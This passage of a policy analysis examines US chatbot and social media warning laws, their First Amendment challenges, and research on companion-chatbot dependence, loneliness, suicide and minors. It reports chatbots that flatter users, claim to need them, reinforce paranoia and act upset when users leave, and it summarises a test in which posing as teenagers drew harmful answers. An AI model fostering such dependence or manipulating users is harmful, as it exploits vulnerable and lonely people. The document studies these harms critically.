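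The same dispute is under way in Minnesota, whose law took effect on July 1, 2026. It requires a mental health warning when adults or minors log in to social media. According to NetChoice, users must acknowledge the warning before continuing. In its first complaint, NetChoice (2026) objected that a site may not add its own words to the label, even to explain that the message is the state's. In its amended complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026), NetChoice describes the health claim as the subject of "intense scholarly and social debate," wording close to the test for "uncontroversial."

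The Minnesota Attorney General's *Brief in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) opens by comparing social media platforms to tobacco companies that denied risks they knew about. The state also argues that its warning label regulates commercial speech and is adequately tailored, according to MLex's *Minnesota moves to dismiss amended US court challenge to social media warnings* (2026). The tobacco comparison may help show that the state has a strong interest, but courts upheld cigarette warnings because nobody could dispute the statements in good faith, not because the companies had behaved badly.

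The judge did not block Minnesota's law before it took effect, but the state agreed not to enforce it immediately (MPR News, 2026). In August the state argued in another brief that there was "little risk that the Act will chill speech" (MediaPost, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*, 2026).

### How a chatbot warning would fare

No appeals court has ruled on a risk warning for chatbots. A company challenging one would probably first argue that its chatbot's output is protected speech, as platforms do with their feeds. Courts are divided on whether algorithmic output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death that she was not prepared to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that early stage, and the parties later agreed to settle. Colorado's brief cites an August 2026 ruling from California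 that feeds based on algorithms' "number-crunching" are not expressive. A developer could reply that it trains its model to follow written principles about what to say, which resembles the editorial judgment the Supreme Court has protected.

Whether an AI product's output is speech may matter less than whether the warning is a commercial disclosure about what the company sells. Courts reviewed cigarette warnings under the First Amendment because the warnings themselves were speech, even though cigarettes are not. Ohio's disclosure rule for lawyers got the lenient test even though legal advice is speech. Martínez thought courts should focus on the compelled notice, not the company's other activities.

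A chatbot warning has some advantages there. Companion chatbots are products with paying subscribers, and the company's own model writes the replies. A warning about dependence or very long sessions concerns the use of the product, like most safety labels. A warning about sexual conversations looks more like the labels on explicit video games that a federal appeals court struck down in 2006. A state would also do better to require facts about each chatbot than a judgment on all of them. California's suitability sentence is about companion chatbots as a class, and that feature counted against Colorado's notices.

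A notice that the user is dealing with an AI is the easiest warning to defend in court, because it is true and the company knows it. The suitability sentence in California's SB 243 is harder to classify. It is so hedged that few people would deny it, but "suitable" is a judgment about children's welfare, and a company could object to having to make it. A statement that companion chatbots cause depression or suicide would be the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, since researchers haven't established how often that happens, if it does.

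Attributing a contested claim to an authority helps the government only a little. California's social media label, which starts in 2027, cites the US Surgeon General as warning that social media has not been proven safe for young users. The Surgeon General did issue that warning, but California's glyphosate text also accurately reported two agencies' conclusions. A Texas law similarly required food labels stating that foreign authorities do not recommend certain ingredients. A federal court blocked its enforcement against the trade associations that sued and their members, according to FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Preliminarily Enjoins Texas Labeling Law* (2026).

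The safest statements tend to tell users what they already know, which is probably why the "AI, not human" label did so little in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The government can avoid this problem by requiring companies to disclose facts that they know and users don't. For example, the successful card in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial disclosed the company's instructions to the chatbot, which a company could hardly dispute. A developer's measured rate of sycophantic answers would be similarly hard to dispute if the government specified how to measure it.

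Laws that require companies to collect evidence can also face First Amendment challenges. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses report the risks their services posed to children, because it forced them to give "highly subjective opinions about content-related harms to children," as Martínez quotes the court. The risk assessments that California will require from chatbot operators in 2027 could face the same objection. Operators would find it harder to challenge a requirement to report numbers, such as how many users they referred to a crisis line.

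Other countries give governments more room to require warnings. The European Union requires health warnings over 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs, and its highest court upheld the rule in 2016. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a federal warning requirement in 1995, largely because the law did not let companies attribute the message to the government. In 2007 the court upheld warnings that covered half the pack and named Health Canada as the source. Under Canada's approach, the weakest part of Minnesota's law would be the rule that, according to NetChoice, stops a site from explaining whose message the warning is.

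## What warning does the evidence on companion chatbots support?

US states have mostly chosen the chatbot notices that are easiest to defend in court. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Legislators hope that reminding users they are talking to an AI will make them less likely to depend on it. The evidence for their concern about dependence is much stronger than the evidence that these notices reduce it.

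### What the twelve laws require

Tobey and colleagues report that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. The other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve laws except New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors. The states differ most on how often a company must repeat the notice. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* compares the rules in eleven of the states.

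| How often companies must remind users | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours, for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

New York's rule is the simplest. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires a company to state that the user "is not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the company must repeat the statement at least every three hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis line. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

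An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have required bold capital letters and a second sentence saying that the chatbot "is unable to feel human emotion." The enacted law doesn't include that sentence, although some accounts say it does.

California requires less for adults and more for minors. Adults get the notice only where the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person. Users the company knows are minors always get it, plus a reminder every three hours to take a break. Users harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 1119, signed in September 2026, may soon bring more adults under rules written for minors, because it makes operators either determine every user's age or protect everyone as if they were minors (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*).

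The two states also define the product differently. New York covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts tools designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. California covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and its legislative staff think general-purpose models such as ChatGPT can qualify.

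Neither state requires a company to name a harm. California's suitability sentence comes closest.

### Evidence on dependence and loneliness

Many users of companion chatbots behave in ways that look like dependence. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, read 114 conversations donated by 110 adults who used the companion apps Character.AI or Replika. They found signs of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support, in 63.2% of the conversations but only 9.8% of the users' messages. They found evidence of harm in 12 conversations (10.5%). Because the users volunteered their chats and the study had no comparison group, these figures are more useful for describing dependence than for estimating how common it is.

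In 2025 OpenAI and MIT published a larger pair of studies. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes them as a survey of roughly 4,000 ChatGPT users, along with an analysis of their conversations, and a trial that assigned 981 people to different versions of the chatbot for 28 days. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants decided how long to chat beyond a minimum of five minutes a day, so lonely people may have chatted longer. According to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, chatbot use was associated with less loneliness overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether chatting was the reason.

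The best causal evidence comes from a trial that randomized how the chatbot behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change one trait. Here the trait was how much the model seeks a relationship with the user. The strength could be set from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. At high settings the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and acted invested in the user, while at low settings it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths and had them chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people chatted only once.

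People given a warm chatbot (a dose above 0) became more attached than people given a cold one (below 0). On 100-point scales, they were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, felt 10.3 points better understood and were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But they enjoyed it less over time, and the warm chatbots' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to four by the twentieth. About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

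Attachment peaked at a dose of about 0.5 and was lower at 1, where the chatbot's warmth seems to have put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median 2025 model behaved like a chatbot at a dose of 0.28. Commercial chatbots were already close to the level that creates the most attachment, and were getting warmer each year.

The size of these effects is uncertain for several reasons. The trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, not with having no chatbot. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The one-in-23 figure rests on a lenient, one-sided statistical test, and the pattern is a classification of people's ratings, not a clinical diagnosis. On the other hand, participants had little exposure to the chatbots, with 20 ten-minute sessions totaling three hours and 20 minutes.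 That is only slightly longer than the interval before New York's first reminder.

The trial found no average damage to health. After four weeks, people with warm chatbots scored the same on emotional health as people with cold ones (confidence interval ±0.05 standard deviations), and about the same on loneliness and social contact. But people who had talked about emotional topics ended up slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who had discussed politics.

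Evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness comes mostly from brief use. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to one eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Watching YouTube, playing video games and using social media did little to ease it, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Longer trials have been less encouraging. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 new university students each spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely.

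*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 people either chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, far larger than any Kirk and colleagues found.

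These results are compatible because a chat can make someone feel better for an hour, as Kirk and colleagues also found, without making them less lonely a month later. Chatbot use may make some people lonelier over longer periods. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four countries in which lonely people turned to chatbots for company and then tended to become lonelier. The harm seems to be concentrated among people with few other contacts. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among companion users who had small social networks and sought emotional support. Both studies observed people who had chosen to use chatbots, so something else in their lives may explain part of the results.

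### Evidence on suicide and delusions

The only evidence on the most serious harms comes from case reports, lawsuits and simulations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, his mother alleged that he had come to see a chatbot as a romantic partner and had withdrawn from offline activities before he died. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) describes a "wave of lawsuits" from families who blame chatbots for suicides or for violence against others. Lawsuits can reveal chat logs that would otherwise stay private, but a complaint is one side's account, and a settlement leaves its claims untested.

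Two psychiatrists who treat patients in British clinics report in *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) that they have encountered people with emerging psychosis or mania whose chatbots appeared to reinforce their symptoms. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to infer causes from such anecdotes. It proposes a feedback loop in which a chatbot trained to please agrees with a user's suspicion, the user becomes more certain, and the chatbot then adapts to the more extreme view.

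To test whether this could happen, they had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play users with different levels of paranoia and another copy play the chatbot, in 300 conversations of ten turns each. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is evidence about how chatbots adapt, but much weaker evidence about patients, because a chatbot also played the users.

### The seven causal factors

The FDA's seven factors for judging whether a drug causes a reaction can also apply to chatbots, with some adjustment. The table rates the evidence that companion chatbots cause emotional dependence and the evidence that they cause self-harm.

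| Factor | Emotional dependence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of reports | Met | Not met |
| Rates in controlled trials | Partly met | Unmeasured |
| Dose-response | Partly met | Unmeasured |
| Timing | Met | Partly met |
| Stopping and restarting | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Known mechanism | Met | Partly met |
| Same effect from related products | Met | Partly met |

Researchers find signs of dependence whenever they look for them in surveys, interviews and chat logs. Reports of self-harm are alarming, but there are too few of them among so many users to show that chatbots make self-harm more common.

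**Controlled trials.** This factor is only partly met. Kirk and colleagues showed that making a chatbot warmer increases attachment, but their trial had no group without a chatbot, and the small trial that did have one found word games more habit-forming than the chatbot. No trial has been designed to measure self-harm, and average depression and anxiety scores can't rule out severe worsening in a few users. If one user in 1,000 got worse by two standard deviations, the group's average would move by only 0.002 standard deviations, and the trial's margin of error was 25 times that.

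**Dose-response.** Attachment rose with the chatbot's warmth up to a point and then fell, so more warmth isn't always worse. Longer exposure also seemed to matter. When participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, those who had used it for a month were about twice as likely to do so as those who had used it once. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to those two groups. Companies could use their chat logs for a case-control study of self-harm, like the ones on aspirin, but nobody appears to have published one.

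**Timing.** In the trial, attachment grew after researchers assigned the chatbot. In the suicide cases, heavy use came before the deaths, but distress may have come before the heavy use. The 12-month study found that loneliness leads people to chatbots.

Dependence is awkward to test by having people stop and restart use, because it appears when users lose the product. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to Nguyen and colleagues. That suggests they had been attached, but a proper test would follow users for weeks after they stopped, to see whether the craving faded, and again after they returned. Researchers could do this ethically with volunteers and could track suicidal thoughts in the same study.

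There is good evidence for how companion chatbots can cause dependence. Some are built to seem needy, and users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their companions claimed to need them, called the relationship irreplaceable and implied that nobody else understood them. One companion constantly asked its user to reassure it that she loved it. For self-harm, a feedback loop is plausible, but the only experiment on it used simulated patients.

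People become attached to companion apps, to ChatGPT and to plain research chatbots. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 companion users talked to a generic chatbot once a week, and by the third week they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. New York's exemption for tools marketed for other purposes looks risky for this reason, and also because most people in Kirk's trial who had used AI for companionship had used general-purpose chatbots. Reports of suicide also involve both companion apps and ChatGPT, but having several unproven cases doesn't prove any of them.

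The evidence that companion chatbots can cause emotional attachment that is hard to give up would probably meet FDA's standard of reasonable evidence of a causal association. It is less clear that the attachment is serious enough to need a warning, since FDA reserves warnings for clinically significant harms, and the trial found no average loss of health after four weeks. Self-harm is serious enough, but the causal evidence is weaker than the pooled trials FDA had for antidepressants. A legislature that said chatbots "cause suicide" would go beyond the evidence. It could accurately say that some people have died by suicide after intense relationships with chatbots and that nobody knows how often the chatbot contributed.

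### Could reminders do harm?

In February 2026 the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may be ineffective or harmful. Their argument mixes findings with predictions, and the two deserve different weight.

The most important finding is that attached users already know they are talking to a machine. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew the chatbots weren't human and formed strong attachments anyway. Interviews by the research institute Data & Society, described in Oduro's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (2026), also suggest that reminders do little, as do the label trials, in which a bare AI notice changed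 neither people's trust nor their opinions. There is therefore good evidence that reminders are ineffective, at least for adults who are thinking clearly.

The researchers also cite evidence that people confide in chatbots because they don't expect a machine to judge them, that confiding in someone creates closeness, and that some users feel sad because the companion that comforts them isn't real. From this they predict that reminders could encourage people to confide more and so become more attached, or could make isolated people feel more alone. Nobody has tested either prediction, and both are hard to reconcile with the argument that reminders don't work. A notice that tells users nothing new can affect them only by bringing a known fact to mind at a particular moment. If that can cause grief, it might also weaken an attachment.

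Their most serious prediction is that a reminder could lead a user to attempt suicide in order to join the chatbot in its own reality. The evidence for this is very thin. One young person who died by suicide had written in a final message about wanting to join a chatbot. Interviewed in Higley's (2026) *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, Campos-Castillo added that two teenagers who died had repeatedly written "I will shift," a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She said it was unclear whether that interest had led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress had led to both. None of this shows that a reminder played any part. The possibility is still a reason to be careful about wording, particularly that of the rejected New York sentence about emotion, which would have told a lonely person that the companion felt nothing for them.

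### The case for reminders

Bores, a New York legislator who supports the state's law, said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process." This is plausible, and the label trials don't refute it, because their participants had one short conversation about a dispute or a policy, while Bores is concerned with people who have been talking to the same companion for hours.

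Some users are confused, as the Belgian man reportedly was, and a notice could help them most. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, 1% to 2% of people didn't recognize that they had been talking to an AI, though careless answers may explain some of these cases. Even 1% of Character.AI's 20 million users would be 200,000 people.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, using a warm chatbot for a month also raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by 4.9 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. A notice that the chatbot isn't human doesn't contradict that belief, because a user can accept that a companion is a machine and still think it suffers when they leave.

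It isn't known whether a notice helps someone who is delusional. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence and may give too much weight to new information. A notice might therefore correct a false belief unusually well, or the user might incorporate it into the delusion, for example by deciding that the company is censoring the companion.

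The three-hour rule shows the repeated notice only to people who have just talked to a chatbot for three hours. These users are the most likely to need an interruption and, if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, also the most likely to be hurt by one. No published trial has studied these users.

### Which wording the evidence supports

A notice stating only that the chatbot is an AI is worth requiring once, at the start of a conversation. It is true, takes a second to read, and may help the small number of people who think they are talking to a person. The evidence doesn't support showing it to everyone every three hours. States adopted that requirement without knowing whether the repeated notice has any effect, though this doesn't mean it does harm.

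A dependence warning rests on better evidence of a hazard, and it can tell users something they may not know. Following FDA's advice on wording, it would name the reaction, say who is at greater risk and suggest an action. It might read: "Some people become attached to chatbots and find it hard to stop, especially if they have few people to talk to. If you are seeing friends less, try cutting down." The one-in-23 figure should be left out for now, because it comes from a single trial that compared two kinds of chatbot. No one has tested whether such a warning reduces dependence, and it could easily have as little effect as the sycophancy labels, which barely changed users' judgment. It could also put off lonely people who would have gained some comfort from a chatbot. The warning is a good candidate for a trial, or for a temporary requirement with a review date, but not yet for a permanent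 law.

The evidence best supports advice given in a crisis. When a user writes about suicide, the chatbot displays a crisis line number and urges the user to contact a person. The case for this doesn't depend on showing that chatbots cause self-harm, because a suicidal user needs help whatever the cause of the distress. Only the people concerned see the advice, so it doesn't deter anyone else or become a familiar banner. It is uncertain how well chatbots can detect a crisis. Dohnány and colleagues point out that automated filters catch only overt statements and miss the slow build-up before them. A count of missed cases would be more useful to a regulator than the count of referrals that California will publish.

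California's AB 1988, as introduced in April 2026, would have gone further. After a user's first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others, the user would see a warning with the crisis line's number. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human employee had reviewed the conversation. The pause could save a life if it led the user to call someone. But it would also take away a companion during a crisis, and users who learned to expect it might hide their thoughts. The bill would have barred companies from describing the pause as a punishment. Some evidence suggests that the way a chatbot and user part matters. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse afterward, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

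Researchers disagree about what to show during an emotional conversation that hasn't reached a crisis. Oduro wants disclosures about the chatbot's limits, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think that reminders that the chatbot isn't human may need to pause at those moments. They are partly talking about different messages, since a user can act on a sign of dependence but not on "I am not human." But both proposals are guesses about how an upset person will react.

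From 2027, Oregon, Idaho and Nebraska will require the three-hour reminder for minors but not for adults. A company could therefore run a test in those states, randomly showing adults no reminder, the standard reminder or a dependence warning. It could compare how soon the groups end their sessions, how much they chat over the following weeks and how often they express distress, and stop the trial early if one group is doing worse.

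## What evidence would justify warnings about minors' use?

Most chatbot warnings aim to protect minors, but the trials that tested such warnings recruited adults. Legislators have often filled the gap by reasoning from social media. In June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, proposed in *The New York Times* that social media carry a label saying it is associated with significant mental health harms for adolescents. Policymakers then called for similar measures on chatbots, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that technology companies help to fund, and it opposes such labels.

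### The social media precedent

Murthy's main figure was that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media have double the risk of symptoms of anxiety and depression. The study behind it followed about 6,600 Americans aged 12 to 15 for a year and adjusted for their earlier mental health, but something else, such as losing a group of friends, could still explain both the heavy use and the symptoms.

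Six months before Murthy's article, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of the research, *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023). It concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, but thought that social media could help some teenagers and hurt others.

Researchers also disagree about the size of the association. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. That is a correlation of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004). If half of all teenagers were heavy users, the average gap in well-being between heavy and light users would be about 0.13 standard deviations.

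A gap that small can still involve many people. Suppose 10% of light users are depressed and symptoms follow a bell curve. Shifting the curve by 0.13 standard deviations would raise the share among heavy users to a little over 12%, or about 24 more cases per 1,000. A gap of that size would justify a warning if social media caused it, so the dispute over cause matters more than the dispute over size.

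Two newer studies strengthen the causal case a little. One, by Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025), followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. When children's social media use rose above their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher the next year, while symptoms did not predict later use. Comparing children with themselves rules out explanations based on fixed differences, such as family background, but not those based on new events in a child's life.

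Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with about 35,000 adults, paying some to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and others for one. The longer break improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, and the Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25. This is good evidence of a small effect, but the trial included no minors.

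This evidence supports Murthy's proposed wording, "associated with," but not "causes." Governments have meanwhile moved beyond labels, some of which are held up by lawsuits. Meta agreed in 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it had deliberately designed features to addict children, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). The settlement doesn't establish that the features addicted children.

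### What researchers know about minors and chatbots

In a Pew Research Center survey of about 1,500 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 64% said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they used them daily. ITIF cites an estimate that one in eight adolescents use chatbots for mental health advice. Representative surveys like Pew's can estimate how many teenagers use chatbots, which case reports cannot do. But surveys may count both a teenager who asks about a breakup and one who asks about suicide as seeking advice.

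Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT for *Fake Friend* (2025). They repeatedly sent 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs through the developer interface and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. They wrote the prompts to find failures, and the consumer app may have had protections that the interface lacked. Like other tests of models, this one shows that a safeguard can fail but doesn't measure how many children ask these questions.

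Teenagers' own accounts show how attachment develops. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for words suggesting attachment, distress or overuse, then used a language model to pick out posts probably written by people aged 13 to 17. They ended with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

Many posts described benefits. One user tried out pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people, and another practiced romantic conversations and then confessed to a crush. Others described giving up sleep and schoolwork, or having a panic attack when the site went down. One felt guilty about pursuing somebody at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew it wasn't real. Some chatbots acted upset when users said they were leaving.

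The teenagers in these accounts felt guilt, grief or distress even though they knew the companion was artificial. This is further reason to doubt that telling teenagers that a chatbot is artificial protects those who are attached to it. But the study didn't compare them with teenagers who believed the chatbot was human. Those teenagers might have been worse off, so the study can't show that knowing made no difference.

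The study also can't show how common the distress is, because the researchers selected posts for signs of trouble and told the model to look especially for dependence. They did not verify anyone's age. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labeled as teenagers' deserved the label, but the model missed about a quarter of the posts that should have had it. Namvarpour and colleagues say their data can't support estimates of prevalence or claims about cause. The accounts are most useful for deciding what a warning should mention, such as lost sleep or panic when the service is unavailable.

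### Why trials on minors are scarce

US rules for federally funded research generally require a parent's permission and the child's agreement. They also restrict studies that expose children to more than minimal risk without a prospect of direct benefit, which would rule out a long companionship trial on vulnerable teenagers. Requiring parental permission also skews the sample, because teenagers who confide in a chatbot because it isn't a parent are unlikely to ask a parent for permission to take part.

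Companies hold the best data on minors, and SB 1119, California's 2026 chatbot law, will give outsiders little access to it. An early version would have required operators' risk assessments to draw on data from actual use, according to Assembly committee staff. It would also have required the attorney general to create a way for researchers to study anonymized audit data. The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires operators only to summarize their evaluations and describe their methods. Audit reports are confidential, and the public gets a high-level summary.

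Some advocates conclude that regulators should accept less evidence for children. If a decisive trial can never be run, requiring one means never warning. Children are also worse than adults at foreseeing consequences, and they didn't choose the product's design. The warning about Reye's syndrome on aspirin labels rested on case-control studies of children, since no one could have randomly given aspirin to children with flu to see who developed it.

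Without trials in minors, the benefits of chatbots go unmeasured along with the harms. The data miss a teenager who rehearses a hard conversation with a chatbot, just as they miss one who stops sleeping. The antidepressant warning was meant to protect young people, but many of them lost care after it was issued. Requiring less evidence where little exists would also reward governments for not collecting it.

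The scarcity of trials justifies accepting other evidence, such as cohort studies, case-control studies and cautious inference from adults, but not a warning that claims more than this evidence shows. It also doesn't excuse a lack of evidence about how warnings affect minors, because showing teenagers two versions of a notice exposes them to almost no risk. Researchers can also run trials that reduce exposure. In early 2026, British researchers announced a trial in Bradford schools, with about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, that would limit some pupils' social media use and compare them with others.

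### California's suitability sentence as a warning

SB 243's warning that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" doesn't state the harm, how often it occurs or what to do about it, all of which FDA wants in a drug warning. It also gives no age, so "some minors" could mean 9-year-olds, 17-year-olds with depression, or both. The California Legislature addressed the warning to "a user" and put it in a different section from the duties that protect users the company knows are minors. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but does not require any test of the warning.

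The legislature also dropped provisions that might have produced better evidence. A 2025 draft reproduced by LegiPlex contained the same sentence, along with provisions for outside audits and an annual count of how often a chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide. The final act kept the sentence but left out both provisions.

If a warning is meant for parents, they have to see it, but it appears in an app that their child uses. Some evidence suggests that parents would respond to a clearer message from an authority. Murthy cited a survey of Latino parents in which 76% said a Surgeon General's warning would lead them to limit or monitor their children's social media use. But people often do less than they say they will. In the pooled trials of sugary drink warnings, the effect on real purchases and consumption was little more than half the effect on hypothetical choices.

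A warning aimed at children could backfire. Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues (2009) showed 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 descriptions of video games, with and without age and violence labels. The labels made the games more attractive, even to the youngest children. A chatbot isn't a violent game, but a 13-year-old who reads that a chatbot doesn't suit some minors may well react the same way.

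A warning to parents could include more without going beyond the evidence: "Some teenagers say they have lost sleep, schoolwork or friendships because of a chatbot. Ask your child what they use it for, and set a time limit." This text could be tested in California, where SB 1119 requires operators to promote parental controls through reminders and tutorials. An operator could randomly send half of parents this text and half a standard reminder, then compare how many in each group linked their accounts and set limits. The test would cost almost nothing and would measure what parents do after receiving the warning.

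### Stronger laws on similar evidence

In September 2026 California passed a package of laws that go well beyond warnings. Large social media companies found negligent in harming children will face penalties of up to $1 million per child, according to the Associated Press. Another law, AB 1709, requires platforms to either bar users under 16 or stop offering them features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, Lecher reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had urged a veto, arguing that the bill defined addictive features so broadly that it would amount to a ban for that age group.

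New York followed on October 28, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). It prohibits twelve kinds of chatbot feature for minors, including claims to be human or to feel emotion, implied personal relationships, unprompted questions about feelings, and encouragement of secrecy or self-harm. One of the twelve is an open-ended category that the attorney general can add to by regulation. An operator that doesn't check ages has to remove the features for everyone. The table compares the law with SB 1119.

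| | California's SB 1119 | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Companion chatbots, as SB 243 defines them | Almost any chatbot that can discuss open-ended topics |
| Flattery | Operators must take reasonable steps against excessive praise | Prohibits flattery and sycophancy |
| Memory | Off by default, with looser rules from age 16 | No use of health or personal details from an earlier session, or after 12 hours |
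| Time | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | No limit |
| Main duties begin | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

The strength of the evidence behind these rules varies. A ban on encouraging a child to hide self-harm is justified without studies of how often chatbots cause suicide, because such messages have no benefit. The bans on simulated emotion and relationships have some support from the Reddit accounts and from Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which warmer chatbots made adults more attached. California's one-hour limit has less support, because the adults in the trial became attached in ten minutes a day, so a child could stay well within the limit and still grow dependent.

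A legislature could justify a ban on features with evidence too weak to justify a label, because the threshold for acting is the burden of a measure divided by the harm it would prevent if the product is dangerous. Suppose chatbots, if dangerous, seriously harm 100 of every million minors a year. A label that prevented two of those cases but imposed a burden equivalent to four would never be worthwhile. Removing features might prevent 40 cases with a burden equivalent to ten, which would be worthwhile if the chance that chatbots are dangerous exceeded 25%. If the burden were equivalent to 30 cases, the threshold would be 75%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how heavily the case for a ban depends on what children would lose.

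New York's law could deprive children of substantial benefits. Its ban on outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a fictional human character may prevent a student from rehearsing a scene with it. Its memory rule would probably stop a tutoring chatbot from recalling that a student mentioned dyslexia last week. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press that several categories were broadly worded or undefined. She asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

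The law does close a gap in New York's earlier one, because it exempts productivity tools only if they can't discuss anything else.

### The dispute over labels

ITIF argues that mandatory labels show concern without protecting anybody. It says most users ignore them, children often don't understand them, and people will come to click them away like cookie banners. It also rejects the comparison with cigarettes, because all cigarettes are harmful for the same chemical reasons, while chatbots differ from one another.

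The trials support ITIF's conclusion better than its explanation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, the AI label failed even though nearly everyone remembered it. ITIF's point about variation is strong, and it weakens the case for California's sentence, which treats every companion alike. ITIF is less convincing when it cites users' preference for flattering chatbots as a reason to allow them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about a quarter of the participants came to want their chatbot more while enjoying it less, so wanting a product is poor evidence that it is good for the user.

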